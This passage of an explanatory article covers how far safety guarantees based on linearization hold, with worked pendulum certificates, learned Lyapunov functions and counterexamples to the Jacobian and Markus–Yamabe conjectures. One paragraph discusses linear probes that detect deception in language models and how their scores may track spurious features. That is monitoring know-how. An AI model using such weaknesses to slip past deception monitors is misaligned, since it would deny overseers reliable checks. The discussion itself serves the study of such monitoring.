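# How far safety guarantees built on local linearization can be trusted

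## What a linearization is and what a guarantee built on it claims

A linearization is the straight-line approximation of a function or system at a chosen point, with slopes equal to the first derivatives there. Engineers use linearizations because they can solve linear equations exactly, but not most nonlinear ones. In many safety arguments, an analyst replaces an aircraft, a robot or a neural network with a linear model that matches it closely near one condition, shows that the linear model is safe, and concludes that the real system is safe too. The last step holds only where the linear model is accurate enough, and the analyst can't determine where that is from the linear model alone.

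### The Jacobian and the remainder

A system's state x is a list of numbers that describes its condition at a given moment. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the speed of swing. The equation x' = f(x) gives the state's rate of change over time, x', as a function f of the current state. An equilibrium x* is a state where f(x*) = 0, so a system that starts there stays there. A pendulum has one equilibrium hanging straight down and another balanced upright. The state at which an engineer linearizes the system is called the operating point, or the trim point in flight control, and is usually an equilibrium.

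Around x* the rule splits into three parts:

f(x) = f(x*) + J(x − x*) + r(x)

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of f at x*. Each entry is the rate at which one component of f changes as one state variable changes. The last term, r(x), is the remainder, the difference between f and its linear approximation. Dropping it gives the linearization. At an equilibrium f(x*) is zero, so the linear model is x' = J(x − x*).

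The size of the remainder depends on curvature, which the second derivatives measure. If they never exceed M in size anywhere between x* and x, then

|r(x)| ≤ (M/2) |x − x*|²

With several variables, M has to limit the curvature in every direction. *On linear and quadratic Lipschitz bounds for twice continuously differentiable functions* (2014) gives a version with a separate limit for each pair of variables. The bound grows with the square of the distance from x*, so going ten times further out multiplies it by a hundred. The curvature at x* alone is not enough to determine M, since the function may bend much more sharply a little further away.

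In a robot arm, the missing term includes forces that grow with the square of the arm's speed, as Slotine and Li (1991) explain in *Applied Nonlinear Control*. A linear controller neglects these forces, so its accuracy falls off quickly as the arm speeds up, and the operator has to keep the arm slow. Slotine and Li also list effects, such as dry friction and the play between gears, that are discontinuous and have no local linear approximation.

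### Lyapunov's indirect method

The theorem that connects the linear model to the real system goes back to the Russian mathematician A. M. Lyapunov. He developed his methods in 1892, but they remained largely unknown outside Russia until about 1960 (Cannon, 2023, *C21 Nonlinear Systems*). The theorem uses the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which can be complex numbers. Their real parts are the rates at which the linear model's basic motions grow (if positive) or decay (if negative). If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, the nonlinear system returns to equilibrium after any sufficiently small disturbance. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the equilibrium is unstable.

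When the largest real part is exactly zero, the theorem does not apply. Cannon's example is x' = −αx|x|, where α is a constant. If α is positive, the system returns to 0 from every starting point, but if α is negative, it goes to infinity from every starting point except 0. The linearization is x' = 0 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. The theorem also does not apply to a frictionless pendulum hanging at rest, for the same reason.

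The proof shows why the theorem gives no number for "sufficiently small". It uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory in a region. Such a function proves that the system settles. For a stable linear model there is a recipe: choose a positive definite matrix Q (the identity will do), solve JᵀP + PJ = −Q for P, and set V(x) = xᵀPx. V then falls along every trajectory of the linear model. In the real system the remainder can push V back up. With the equilibrium at 0, the proof in LibreTexts' *Lypanunov's Indirect Method* shows that V still falls wherever

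‖r(x)‖ / ‖x‖ < λmin(Q) / (2 λmax(P))

Here ‖x‖ is the distance from the equilibrium, and λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the matrix in brackets. The remainder shrinks faster than the distance, so the inequality must hold within some radius. The theorem establishes only that this radius exists. Cannon concludes that a controller designed on the linear model has no guarantee across the system's intended operating range, which may be much larger than the range where the model is accurate.

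Calculating a radius requires a bound on the remainder. Putting the (M/2) bound into the inequality gives a radius of λmin(Q) / (M λmax(P)), provided the bound holds everywhere within that radius. Everything in this formula except M comes from the linear model.

A trajectory can leave a ball even while V is falling, so the safe choice is the largest level set of V (all states where V is below some constant) that fits inside the ball. No trajectory can leave that set, since V would have to rise. Tedrake (2024) explains in *Underactuated Robotics* that such a set lies inside the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the system returns to its equilibrium. A stable linear system returns from every state, but a nonlinear one may have a region of attraction so small that an ordinary disturbance pushes the system out of it. *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws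 to the Falling Leaf Mode* (Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas) bases its whole analysis on this difference.

### A system that is safe only below 1

Slotine and Li give an example with a single state variable:

x' = −x + x²

At x = 0 the Jacobian is −1, so the linear model is x' = −x, which decays to 0 from any starting point. The true system also has an unstable equilibrium at x = 1. Solutions that start below 1 converge to 0, while those that start above 1 reach infinity in finite time. The exact solution from a starting point x₀ is x(t) = x₀ / (x₀ + (1 − x₀)eᵗ), which can be compared directly with the linear prediction x₀e⁻ᵗ.

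| Start x₀ | Linear model at t = 1 | True system at t = 1 | What happens eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −1.84 | −0.44 | returns to 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.039 | returns to 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.77 | returns to 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.40 | 1.33 | infinite at t ≈ 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.74 | already infinite | infinite at t ≈ 0.69 |

When the system starts at 0.1, the linear model is off by about 6%. At 0.9 it is off by more than half, but it still correctly predicts that the system will eventually return. At 1.1 that prediction is wrong, even though the linear model is the same as it was for 0.9.

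With Q = 1, the recipe for a certificate gives P = 1/2 here, so V = x²/2. The second derivative of −x + x² is 2 everywhere, so M = 2 and the radius is exactly 1. The certificate covers every start between −1 and 1. The right endpoint is the true boundary, but the left one is conservative, meaning sound but pessimistic, because the system returns from every negative start. A larger level set of V would reach further left, but V is symmetric, so the set would also include states above 1.

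The linearization of x' = −x + kx² at 0 is still x' = −x for every value of k, so the predicted rate of decay is the same. But the boundary moves to 1/k. With k = 1000, the system grows without bound from any start above 0.001, and an engineer could not tell this from the Jacobian at 0 alone.

### Four things that people call a guarantee

The weakest guarantees describe only the linear model. Examples are "the eigenvalue is −1" and a stability margin, which measures how much the gain or timing of a feedback loop can change before the linear model becomes unstable. Such statements can be correct, and through Lyapunov's theorem they usually imply that some safe region exists, but they don't give its size. In *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that relying on the linear model alone is common in robot planning,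 where software linearizes the dynamics along a planned path and computes a tube of states that the robot might reach. Many planners leave out the linearization error to save time, and Fang and colleagues call the resulting tubes heuristic.

A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, so a sound bound must include the remainder. The interval from −1 to 1 in the example is a sound result. For larger systems, Fang and colleagues start from Taylor's theorem, which gives each component of the remainder as ½δᵀH(ξ)δ, where δ is the displacement from the operating point and H(ξ) is the matrix of second derivatives at some point ξ. Because ξ is unknown, earlier methods enclose H over the whole region of interest and take the worst case. Fang and colleagues instead move away from the operating point one coordinate at a time, which lets them bound many of the second derivatives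 over only part of the region. Their bound is still sound, and for a region centred on the operating point it is never looser than the earlier ones. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) also bounds a Taylor remainder, by adding to the linear model a box large enough to contain every possible remainder. Other planners' proofs assume that a bound will be supplied, so they are only as reliable as that bound.

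Sound bounds can be too loose to use. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) reports an attempt to certify a simulated device that uses waves to solve physics equations. The second-order terms were about twice as large as the first-order ones (0.27 against 0.13), and this strong curvature limited the method to small ranges of device settings. A bound is also sound only under its stated assumptions. This one assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round. Rounding every step in the pessimistic direction would fix that problem.

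An estimated bound on the remainder is easy to mistake for a proven one. To get the estimate, an analyst samples the remainder at many points and takes the largest value found. The true maximum is at least that large, so any error makes the estimate too optimistic. Analysts often multiply the estimate by a safety factor to compensate.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how much can depend on this choice. They ask whether an attention head, a component of a language model that selects which words to draw on, keeps selecting the same word when the input shifts slightly. They have a proof for the model's first layer, but for deeper layers they linearize the stack of layers at the input and use the largest sampled remainder, multiplied by 1.5 or 2. They could instead use a proved bound based on a Lipschitz constant (an upper limit on how fast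 a function's output can change per unit change of input), but on a four-layer test model that bound was at least 75 times the sampled figure. Zhang and colleagues call all their certified results sound, but the deeper ones are estimates by the definition above, since the true remainder could exceed twice the largest sample. They searched for counterexamples across 450 combinations of input and disturbance size and found none, which is decent evidence that the estimates are good, but not proof.

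The last kind of claim is a measured success rate. If a tester runs x' = −x + x² from starting points spread evenly between −1 and 1.02, about 99% of the runs return to 0. If the starting points are spread between 0 and 2 instead, the rate drops to 50%, even though the system is the same. The rate depends on both the system and the choice of tests, so it carries over to actual use only if actual use resembles the tests. Chakraborty and colleagues use random simulation to search for diverging trajectories, because one such trajectory proves that the region of attraction does not extend past its starting point. They rely on Lyapunov functions to establish the safe region, because no finite number of successful runs can prove that every starting point in between is safe.

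### Linearity in control, network verification and probes

Control engineers linearize dynamics. Their problem is harder because an error at one moment changes the state at the next, so a small remainder can move the system to a state where the remainder is large.

A basic task in neural network verification is to check whether a fixed network's output, with no change over time, stays acceptable for every input within a stated distance of a given one. One way to do this is to use a tangent with a bounded remainder. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) does this for networks with smooth activation functions by bounding their curvature. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) goes one order further and bounds a cubic remainder, which helps most when the allowed changes to the input are small. But many networks use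 the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU has no second derivative at zero, where its graph has a kink, so the (M/2) bound fails for any range that crosses that point.

Verifiers often use a linear relaxation, a pair of straight-line bounds that enclose the function everywhere on a stated range. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how they build one for a whole network by combining relaxations of its parts, with all of the looseness coming from the nonlinear parts. The bounding lines need not have the same slope as the tangent at any particular point, so Fang and colleagues have to add a correction for the difference in slope to get the error of a Jacobian model of a neural network. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) combines linearization with relaxation by fixing one slope for each activation and then bounding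 the deviation from that slope over the full range of disturbances.

A linear probe is linear in a different sense. Researchers record a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, and fit a weighted sum of them to examples labelled for some property, such as whether an answer is deceptive. The score is w·a + b, where a is the list of activations and w and b come from the fitting. The probe isn't made by differentiating a function, so there is no operating point where it matches a function exactly and near which it becomes more accurate. It therefore has no remainder to bound.

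The weak point of a linear probe for deception is the link between its score and deception. The fitted weights may track something that happened to accompany deception in the labelled examples, such as a topic or writing style, and the link can break on new data even when the activations barely move. A verifier could in principle prove that the score stays above a threshold for every small change to an input. The proof would be sound, but whether the score indicates deception would still depend on the labelled examples.

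## A damped pendulum: computing the region where a linear guarantee holds

For a pendulum with friction, a page of algebra is enough to calculate the size of a safe region, and the pendulum is simple enough to compare the answer with the truth. Let θ be the angle from hanging straight down, in radians, and ω the speed of swing. With time measured in suitable units and a fairly strong friction, the pendulum obeys

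θ' = ω

ω' = −sin θ − ω

Its two equilibria, hanging and upright, are at θ = 0 and θ = π (180 degrees).

### Solving the Lyapunov equation

Near θ = 0, sin θ is close to θ, so the linear model replaces the second line with ω' = −θ − ω. Its Jacobian is J = [[0, 1], [−1, −1]]. Both eigenvalues have real part −0.5, so the linear model returns to rest from every starting state, including upright.

Engineers call the recipe's equation, JᵀP + PJ = −Q, the Lyapunov equation. Take Q to be the identity and write P = [[a, b], [b, c]]. Multiplying out gives three equations:

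−2b = −1

a − b − c = 0

2b − 2c = −1

So b = 0.5, c = 1 and a = 1.5. The Lyapunov function is V = xᵀPx = 1.5θ² + θω + ω².

Schuster (2024) proves in *Nonlinear Systems and Control* that this equation has exactly one positive definite solution whenever the linear model is stable, and writes that solution as an integral over all future time. When Q is the identity, V(x) is the squared distance from equilibrium, added up over time along the linear model's path from x back to rest. V falls along that path because less of the path remains.

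### From the remainder to a radius

The remainder appears only in the second equation, where it equals θ − sin θ. Along the real pendulum's motion, V changes at the rate

V' = −(θ² + ω²) + (θ + 2ω)(θ − sin θ)

The first term comes from the linear model and always pulls V down. The second comes from the remainder and can push V up. To limit it, use |θ − sin θ| ≤ |θ|³/6, which holds for every angle. If ‖x‖ is the length of the state (θ, ω), then |θ| is at most ‖x‖ and |θ + 2ω| is at most √5 ‖x‖. Therefore

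V' ≤ −‖x‖² + (√5/6) ‖x‖⁴

The right-hand side is negative when 0 < ‖x‖² < 6/√5 ≈ 2.68, so V falls wherever the state's length is below about 1.64.

The pendulum can still leave this ball while V is falling. If it starts at θ = 1.5, moving outward at speed 0.65, the state's length is 1.635, just inside the ball. By the time the pendulum momentarily stops at about θ = 1.65, it is outside the ball, and V has dropped from 4.77 to 4.08. The inequality gives no information outside the ball.

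This pendulum does come back, but some systems don't. *Exponential Stability & Region of Attraction*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂. A Lyapunov function for this system decreases throughout the strip where x₁ is between −√3 and √3. But a trajectory that starts inside the strip, at x₁ = 1.7 and x₂ = 5, crosses its edge, where the restoring force reverses, and x₁ then grows without bound.

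The certified set is therefore the largest sublevel set of V inside the ball. The lowest value of V on the ball's edge is λmin(P) times the radius squared. The eigenvalues of P are 0.691 and 1.809, and the radius squared is 2.68, so the certificate covers every state with V below 0.691 × 2.68 ≈ 1.85. When the pendulum is released from rest, ω = 0 and V = 1.5θ², so the certificate covers release angles up to 1.11 radians, or about 64 degrees.

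### What made the answer too small

Much of the shortfall comes from the crude bounds rather than from V. The calculation bounded |θ| by ‖x‖ and |θ + 2ω| by √5 ‖x‖ separately, but no state except rest reaches both bounds, because the first requires ω = 0 and the second requires ω = 2θ. The largest value of (θ + 2ω)θ³ is 1.35 ‖x‖⁴, compared with the 2.24 ‖x‖⁴ given by the cruder bound. With this correction, the radius grows to 2.11, the certified level to 3.07 and the release angle to 82 degrees.

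An engineer can also search directly for the largest level set of V on which V' is negative, without using the ball. A numerical search along the curve V' = 0 puts that level at about 10.1, which covers releases up to 148 degrees, compared with 64 degrees earlier for the same V. A proof would also require a bound on the search's numerical error. The lecture slides show the same effect on a different oscillator, where P happens to have the same two eigenvalues. As the bounds tighten, the certified level rises from 0.618 to 0.80 and then to 2.25.

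Tedrake recommends taking V from the linearization as a candidate, then testing it on the nonlinear system. Software can also improve the candidate. *Enhanced Estimation of Region of Attraction Using Union Theorem in Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Biswas, Ignatyev and colleagues, 2024) does this with a model aircraft.

### The energy function and LaSalle's principle

We can find the true limit from the pendulum's energy, E = ω²/2 + 1 − cos θ. When we differentiate E with respect to time, the sine terms cancel exactly, leaving E' = −ω². So friction removes energy whenever the pendulum moves, and there is no remainder to bound.

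But E' is zero, not negative, each time the pendulum stops at the end of a swing. So E alone proves only that the pendulum stays near the bottom if it starts near it, not that it settles there. LaSalle's principle can be used to prove that it settles. Schuster states the principle for a closed and bounded set that is invariant, meaning that no trajectory leaves it. If E never increases on that set, every trajectory in it approaches the largest invariant set where E' = 0.

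A pendulum released from rest at an angle θ₀ below 180 degrees has energy 1 − cos θ₀. It can't swing past θ₀ on either side, because that would take more energy than it has, and its speed is limited for the same reason. So it stays in a closed and bounded set, where E' is zero only if ω = 0. The pendulum can stay at ω = 0 only if ω' = 0 too, which means sin θ = 0, and the only such angle in the set is θ = 0. By LaSalle's principle, the pendulum settles at the bottom.

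This proof covers every release from rest below 180 degrees, and at exactly 180 degrees the pendulum stays balanced. Every angle the linear certificate covered was safe, but the first version left out almost two thirds of the safe angles.

For some starts, though, the quadratic V does better than the energy function. One example is a pendulum struck while it hangs at the bottom. The energy argument covers speeds only up to 2, because a faster pendulum would reach the top if there were no friction. With friction, numerical integration puts the true limit at about 4.3.

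| Certificate | Release from rest, up to | Push from the bottom, up to |
|---|---|---|
| V below 1.85 (first bound) | 64° | 1.36 |
| V below 3.07 (corrected bound) | 82° | 1.75 |
| V below about 10.1 (numerical search) | 148° | 3.17 |
| Energy below 2 | 180° | 2.00 |
| True limit | 180° | about 4.3 |

A start is safe if any one valid certificate covers it, so an engineer can use V and the energy together.

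### The general formula and its factors

The pendulum's remainder has a convenient cubic bound, but for most systems an engineer has only the general (M/2) bound and the radius it gives, λmin(Q) / (M λmax(P)). The numerator is the slowest rate, per unit of squared distance, at which the linear model lowers V. The denominator measures how strongly the remainder can raise V.

A larger curvature bound M gives a smaller radius. For the pendulum, M = 1 is valid at every angle because the second derivative of sin θ never exceeds 1 in size. The radius is then 1/1.809 ≈ 0.55, and the certificate covers releases only up to about 21 degrees. The cubic bound did better because the sine curve has no curvature at θ = 0, which a single worst-case M ignores. The engineer can use a smaller M if it holds throughout the ball being certified. Because the sine curve bends less near θ = 0, this raises the radius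 to 0.78. But M now depends on the radius and the radius on M, so the engineer has to check that the two agree.

A large P also shrinks the radius. P is large when the linear model settles slowly, because V adds up squared distance over the whole return to rest. Cutting the friction to a tenth, so that ω' = −sin θ − 0.1ω, raises the largest eigenvalue of P from 1.8 to 10.5. Even with the cubic bound, the certified release angle drops from 64 degrees to about 31. The true limit is still 180 degrees, since the energy proof works for any positive friction.

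Multiplying Q by ten doesn't help, because P also grows tenfold and the ratio stays the same. Reshaping Q doesn't help either. If its smallest eigenvalue stays at 1, raising any other eigenvalue can only make P larger, so the identity already gives the largest radius this formula allows.

When P is badly scaled, fitting the level set inside the ball shrinks the certified region further. Level sets of V are ellipses, or ellipsoids in higher dimensions, and a long, thin one touches the ball at its two ends but leaves most of the ball uncovered. The largest ball that fits inside the certified set has √(λmin(P)/λmax(P)) times the radius of the original ball. This factor is 0.62 for the pendulum, but it would be 0.01 if the largest and smallest eigenvalues of P differed by a factor of 10,000. Poorly matched units for the state variables can be enough to cause such a difference, and changing the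 units then recovers some of the loss.

### Learned Lyapunov functions

When a neural network controls the system, the algebra is too long to do by hand. Researchers now often train a second network as the Lyapunov function and have software check it.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, still begin with a linearization, first training the controller to imitate a standard linear one designed from it. They then train the controller and the Lyapunov function V together. In their most successful design, V is half the squared length of a warped copy of the state. The warping network can stretch or shrink distances only within fixed limits, so V is positive away from equilibrium by construction, and only its decrease needs checking. To check this, they divide the region into boxes, enclose the dynamics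 on each box between linear bounds, and compute an upper limit on how much V could rise in one time step. If the limit is negative on every box, V falls throughout the region, and they certify a level set inside the region. They then check successive rings around the region until one fails.

They compared this design with a plain quadratic xᵀPx on two systems, with five training runs each. The figures are average certified areas, in units of angle times speed for the pendulum and distance times angle for the vehicle.

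| System | Learned V | Quadratic V |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, original region | 132 | 60 |
| Inverted pendulum, after adding rings | 821 | 324 |
| Vehicle following a circle, original region | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Vehicle following a circle, after adding rings | 24.2 | 55.8 |

The learned function more than doubled the certified area for the pendulum. For the vehicle, it did slightly better in the training region but much worse once the region was enlarged. A flexible function can fit the training region closely and then fail just outside it, where a simple quadratic may still work. The pendulum areas are large partly because the motor can exert about eight times the maximum torque from gravity.

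These proofs apply to a model that moves in steps of 0.05 seconds, not to the continuous pendulum. They also leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where V changes so little that the software can't reliably determine the sign of the change. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that they therefore haven't proved the system settles exactly at the equilibrium.

The linearization can cover that gap around the equilibrium, provided it certifies a region at least as large. In *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) do this by adding a quadratic term to the neural term in the Lyapunov function V. They split the dynamics into a linear part and a remainder, bound the remainder with second derivatives, and choose the quadratic term so that V must decrease along trajectories near the equilibrium. Software checks the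 rest of the region.

The software also has to distinguish a region where V falls from a region that no trajectory leaves. Many verifiers accept only boxes as input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) warns that a test requiring V to fall everywhere in a box often fails even when a valid certificate exists, because the corners of the box may lie outside every safe level set. The tutorial instead checks a weaker condition at each point of the box: either V is above the chosen level, or V falls and the next state stays in the box.

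Proofs become much harder as the number of state variables grows. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) certified regions with an average area of 2,946 for a pendulum with a strong motor, against 488 for the best earlier method tested. The pendulum has two state variables, and the verifier took 3.6 seconds, while an older solver took about 1,480 seconds. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four, the verifier took 21 hours. For systems with six, the researchers couldn't prove the full result and relied on a targeted search for counterexamples. For a drone with twelve, they had to rely on simulation. More than a million simulated flights all returned to equilibrium, but longer searches still often found states where V failed to fall.

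The cart shows the difference between simulation and proof more clearly. When Li and colleagues left out the second stage of training, every run passed the simulation test but failed the search for counterexamples. This means the Lyapunov functions didn't prove that the controllers were safe, though they may have been.

A region fitted to simulations can also include starting points that are known to be unsafe. Lai, Cunis and Burlion (2021), in *Nonlinear Trajectory-Based Region of Attraction Estimation for Aircraft Dynamics Analysis*, fitted a Lyapunov function to 8,565 simulated flights of a scale-model airliner. They tried to require that every diverging flight start outside the estimated region, but their solver couldn't satisfy all the constraints. Of the 7,225 flights that diverged, 261 started inside the estimated region.

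## Polynomial maps and systems that pass every local test and fail globally

The pendulum certificates started from a linearization at one point, and most of the work went into bounding the remainder away from it. An engineer could try to avoid that work by checking the linearization at every state instead. This works with one state variable. For x' = −x + x², the Jacobian is −1 + 2x, which is positive above x = 0.5, so the check fails before x reaches the boundary at 1. With more variables, a system can pass the check at every point and still fail globally. Two well-known conjectures said this was impossible under certain conditions, and both are false.

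### The Jacobian conjecture

The first conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of n numbers into another list of n numbers. The determinant of a map's Jacobian is the factor by which the linearization scales volumes. If this determinant is nonzero at a point, the inverse function theorem guarantees that the map is invertible near that point, so different inputs there give different outputs. A smooth map can have a nonzero determinant everywhere and still not be invertible as a whole. For example, the map from (x, y) to (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) has determinant e²ˣ, which is never zero, but adding 2π to y gives the same output.

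The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, held that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) describes it as the claim that local invertibility implies global invertibility.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved it in July 2026 with the company's AI model Claude Fable. His map turns (x, y, z) into (a, b, c), where

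a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 at every point. This is easy to check where x = y = 0, because the rows of the Jacobian there are (0, 0, 1), (3z, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0). Checking it elsewhere takes a page of algebra. Tao points out that a determinant of this degree could have 1,329 non-constant coefficients, and all of them have to be zero. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search was unlikely to find the map.

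Now take the input (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and

a = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

b = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

c = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The input (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also gives (−1/4, 0, 0). So does (0, 0, −1/4), where the formulas reduce to a = z and b = c = 0. The map is therefore not invertible overall, even though it is invertible near every point.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked all of this in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, using Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a proof. They also extended the counterexample to every higher dimension by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged. The two-variable case was still open in August 2026, according to *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

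Some algebra shows how three inputs can share an output without ever meeting. For any input with x ≠ 0, let s = (1 + xy)/x. Substituting the formulas for a, b and c gives

cs³ − 2s² + bs − 2a = 0

Once the output is fixed, this is a cubic equation for s, with up to three roots. If P(s) is the left-hand side, each root gives one input, with x = 2/P′(s). For the output (−1/4, 0, 0), the equation becomes −2s² + 1/2 = 0, whose roots ±1/2 give x = −1 and x = 1. The third input, at x = 0, replaces the root that disappears when c = 0. Two inputs could merge only at a double root, but P′(s) is zero there and x would be infinite, so there is no point at which a local test could detect the merger. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) explains the map geometrically, as a sweep along the tangent lines of a plane curve, and uses this idea to build maps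 in which a typical output has arbitrarily many inputs.

A constant Jacobian determinant fixes only how the map scales volumes, so the map can shrink one direction by a large factor if it stretches another to compensate. At the point (0, 0, z), the Jacobian turns the step (−1/(3z), 1, 0) into (0, 0, −2/(3z)), which at z = 100 is shorter by a factor of about 150. This factor grows further out, and the neighbourhood in which the map is invertible has no guaranteed minimum size.

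A test that requires a uniform lower bound would have caught this failure. In the proceedings *A conference on Polynomial Maps and the Jacobian Conjecture* (1998), Chamberland and Meisters report a proof that a smooth map is one-to-one if there is a single constant c > 0 such that the Jacobian, at every point, maps every step to one at least c times as long.

### The Markus–Yamabe conjecture

In 1960 Markus and Yamabe asked a similar question about systems that change over time. If the Jacobian's eigenvalues have negative real parts at every state, does the system return to equilibrium from every state? Lyapunov's indirect method requires this condition only at the equilibrium, and it guarantees a return only from nearby states.

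It does with one or two state variables, but not with three or more, as Castañeda and Rebollo-Perdomo (2026) recount in *A family of Hurwitz polynomial vector fields in ℝ³*. Anna Cima and four co-authors published this counterexample in 1997:

x' = −x + z(x + yz)²

y' = −y − (x + yz)²

z' = −z

Write w for x + yz. The rows of the Jacobian are

(−1 + 2zw, 2z²w, w² + 2yzw)

(−2w, −1 − 2zw, −2yw)

(0, 0, −1)

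The last row gives one eigenvalue, −1. The other two are the eigenvalues of the upper-left 2×2 block. Their sum is the block's trace, −2, and their product is its determinant, 1 − 4z²w² + 4z²w² = 1, so both are −1. All three eigenvalues are therefore −1 at every state.

Yet x = 18eᵗ, y = −12e²ᵗ, z = e⁻ᵗ is a solution. Here w = 18eᵗ − 12eᵗ = 6eᵗ, so w² = 36e²ᵗ. The first equation then gives −18eᵗ + 36eᵗ = 18eᵗ, which is x', and the second gives 12e²ᵗ − 36e²ᵗ = −24e²ᵗ, which is y'. By t = 5, x is about 2,700 and y is about −264,000. This trajectory passes within about six units of the equilibrium, so a solution can diverge even when it starts that close.

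In the same proceedings, Cima, Gasull and Mañosas explain how to find such solutions. The equations keep their form when x, y and z are multiplied by λ, λ² and 1/λ respectively. This suggests looking for solutions with x, y and z proportional to eᵏᵗ, e²ᵏᵗ and e⁻ᵏᵗ, which reduces the differential equations to algebraic ones. Their *A polynomial class of Markus-Yamabe counterexamples* (1997) extends the method to a family of systems.

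The eigenvalues are misleading because they describe only the long-run behavior under a constant Jacobian. At the point (18, −12, 1), the Jacobian's first row is (11, 12, −108), so a small displacement in x at first grows at a rate of 11. If the Jacobian stayed fixed there, the displacement would eventually decay. But the Jacobian changes as the state moves, and some of its entries keep growing in magnitude.

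A system can also fail without its trajectories escaping to infinity. Castañeda and Rebollo-Perdomo built polynomial systems in three variables whose Jacobian eigenvalues have negative real parts everywhere, yet which have a stable oscillation, a circle of radius 2 at height z = −0.4. Trajectories that start near the circle approach it and never reach the equilibrium. The mathematician Gary Meisters had written in the 1990s that such an orbit was "surely impossible" for polynomial systems.

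The two conjectures are closely connected. *Injectivity and Almost Global Stability of Hurwitz Vector Fields* (Castañeda and Guíñez, 2015) restates a theorem about maps of the form x + H(x), where every eigenvalue of H's Jacobian is zero everywhere. If all such maps were one-to-one in every dimension, the Jacobian conjecture would be true. Alpöge's result shows that it is false, so at least one of these maps sends two different states to the same value. Negating that map and adding the shared value gives a system with at least two equilibria, although every eigenvalue of its Jacobian is −1 at every state. The theorem alone doesn't determine how many variables such a system needs.

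### The Kalman conjecture and hidden oscillations

The engineer Rudolf Kalman had proposed a narrower version for control systems in 1957. His feedback loop is linear except for one element φ, such as an actuator whose output levels off for large commands:

x' = Ax + bφ(cᵀx)

The Jacobian at any state is A + φ′bcᵀ, the matrix of a linear loop whose gain equals the local slope φ′. Kalman considered it intuitively clear that if the loop is stable for every constant gain in the range of slopes, every trajectory settles at a single equilibrium. Llibre and Zhang (2021) report in *The Markus–Yamabe conjecture for continuous and discontinuous piecewise linear differential systems* that this conjecture is true for up to three state variables, and that Bernat and Llibre published the first counterexample with four in 1996.

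*Coexistence of hidden attractors and multistability in counterexamples to the Kalman conjecture* (Kuznetsov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2019) describes a four-variable system whose nonlinearity, φ(σ) = tanh(σ/0.01), switches smoothly between −1 and 1. The slopes of φ lie between 0 and 100, well within the range of constant gains for which the linear loop is stable (all those above about −0.043). In simulation, the system still has three stable oscillations alongside its stable equilibrium. The describing function method, a standard engineering approximation for predicting oscillations, predicts none.

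Kuznetsov and Leonov, in *Hidden attractors in dynamical systems*, call an oscillation hidden if no trajectory that starts close enough to an equilibrium settles into the oscillation. The usual way to find an oscillation is to start a simulation near an unstable equilibrium and watch where the state goes. If the only equilibrium is stable, every simulation started near it returns to it. Random starting points can also miss the oscillation, since the set of states that lead to it may be very small, especially in systems with many variables.

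Kuznetsov and colleagues had to find their oscillations indirectly, by first replacing φ with an abrupt switch, for which they could compute the oscillations. They then changed the switch into the smooth function in small steps, starting each simulation from the state where the last one ended. One of the oscillations passes near (0.63, 3.73, 0, −3.47). To check its stability, they ran simulations from a grid of nearby points, and all of them converged to the oscillation. This is numerical evidence, not a proof. An engineer who simulated only from near the equilibrium would have seen no sign of the oscillations.

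### Linearizing along a moving trajectory

Engineers also linearize around a planned motion, such as a robot's path, which makes the Jacobian change with time. The system of Cima and co-authors shows that negative eigenvalues at every moment do not then guarantee stability. Shifting its escaping trajectory slightly in time gives a displacement proportional to (18eᵗ, −24e²ᵗ, −e⁻ᵗ). This displacement solves the linearized equations exactly and grows like e²ᵗ, although the eigenvalues stay at −1.

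A better measure for a changing Jacobian is the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which a displacement grows or decays. If all the exponents are negative, every solution of the linearized equations decays. But the remainder can still reverse the outcome, which is known as the Perron effect after the mathematician Oskar Perron. His example, with particular numbers filled in, is

x₁' = −0.505x₁

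x₂' = (sin(ln(t + 1)) + cos(ln(t + 1)) − 1.01)x₂ + x₁²

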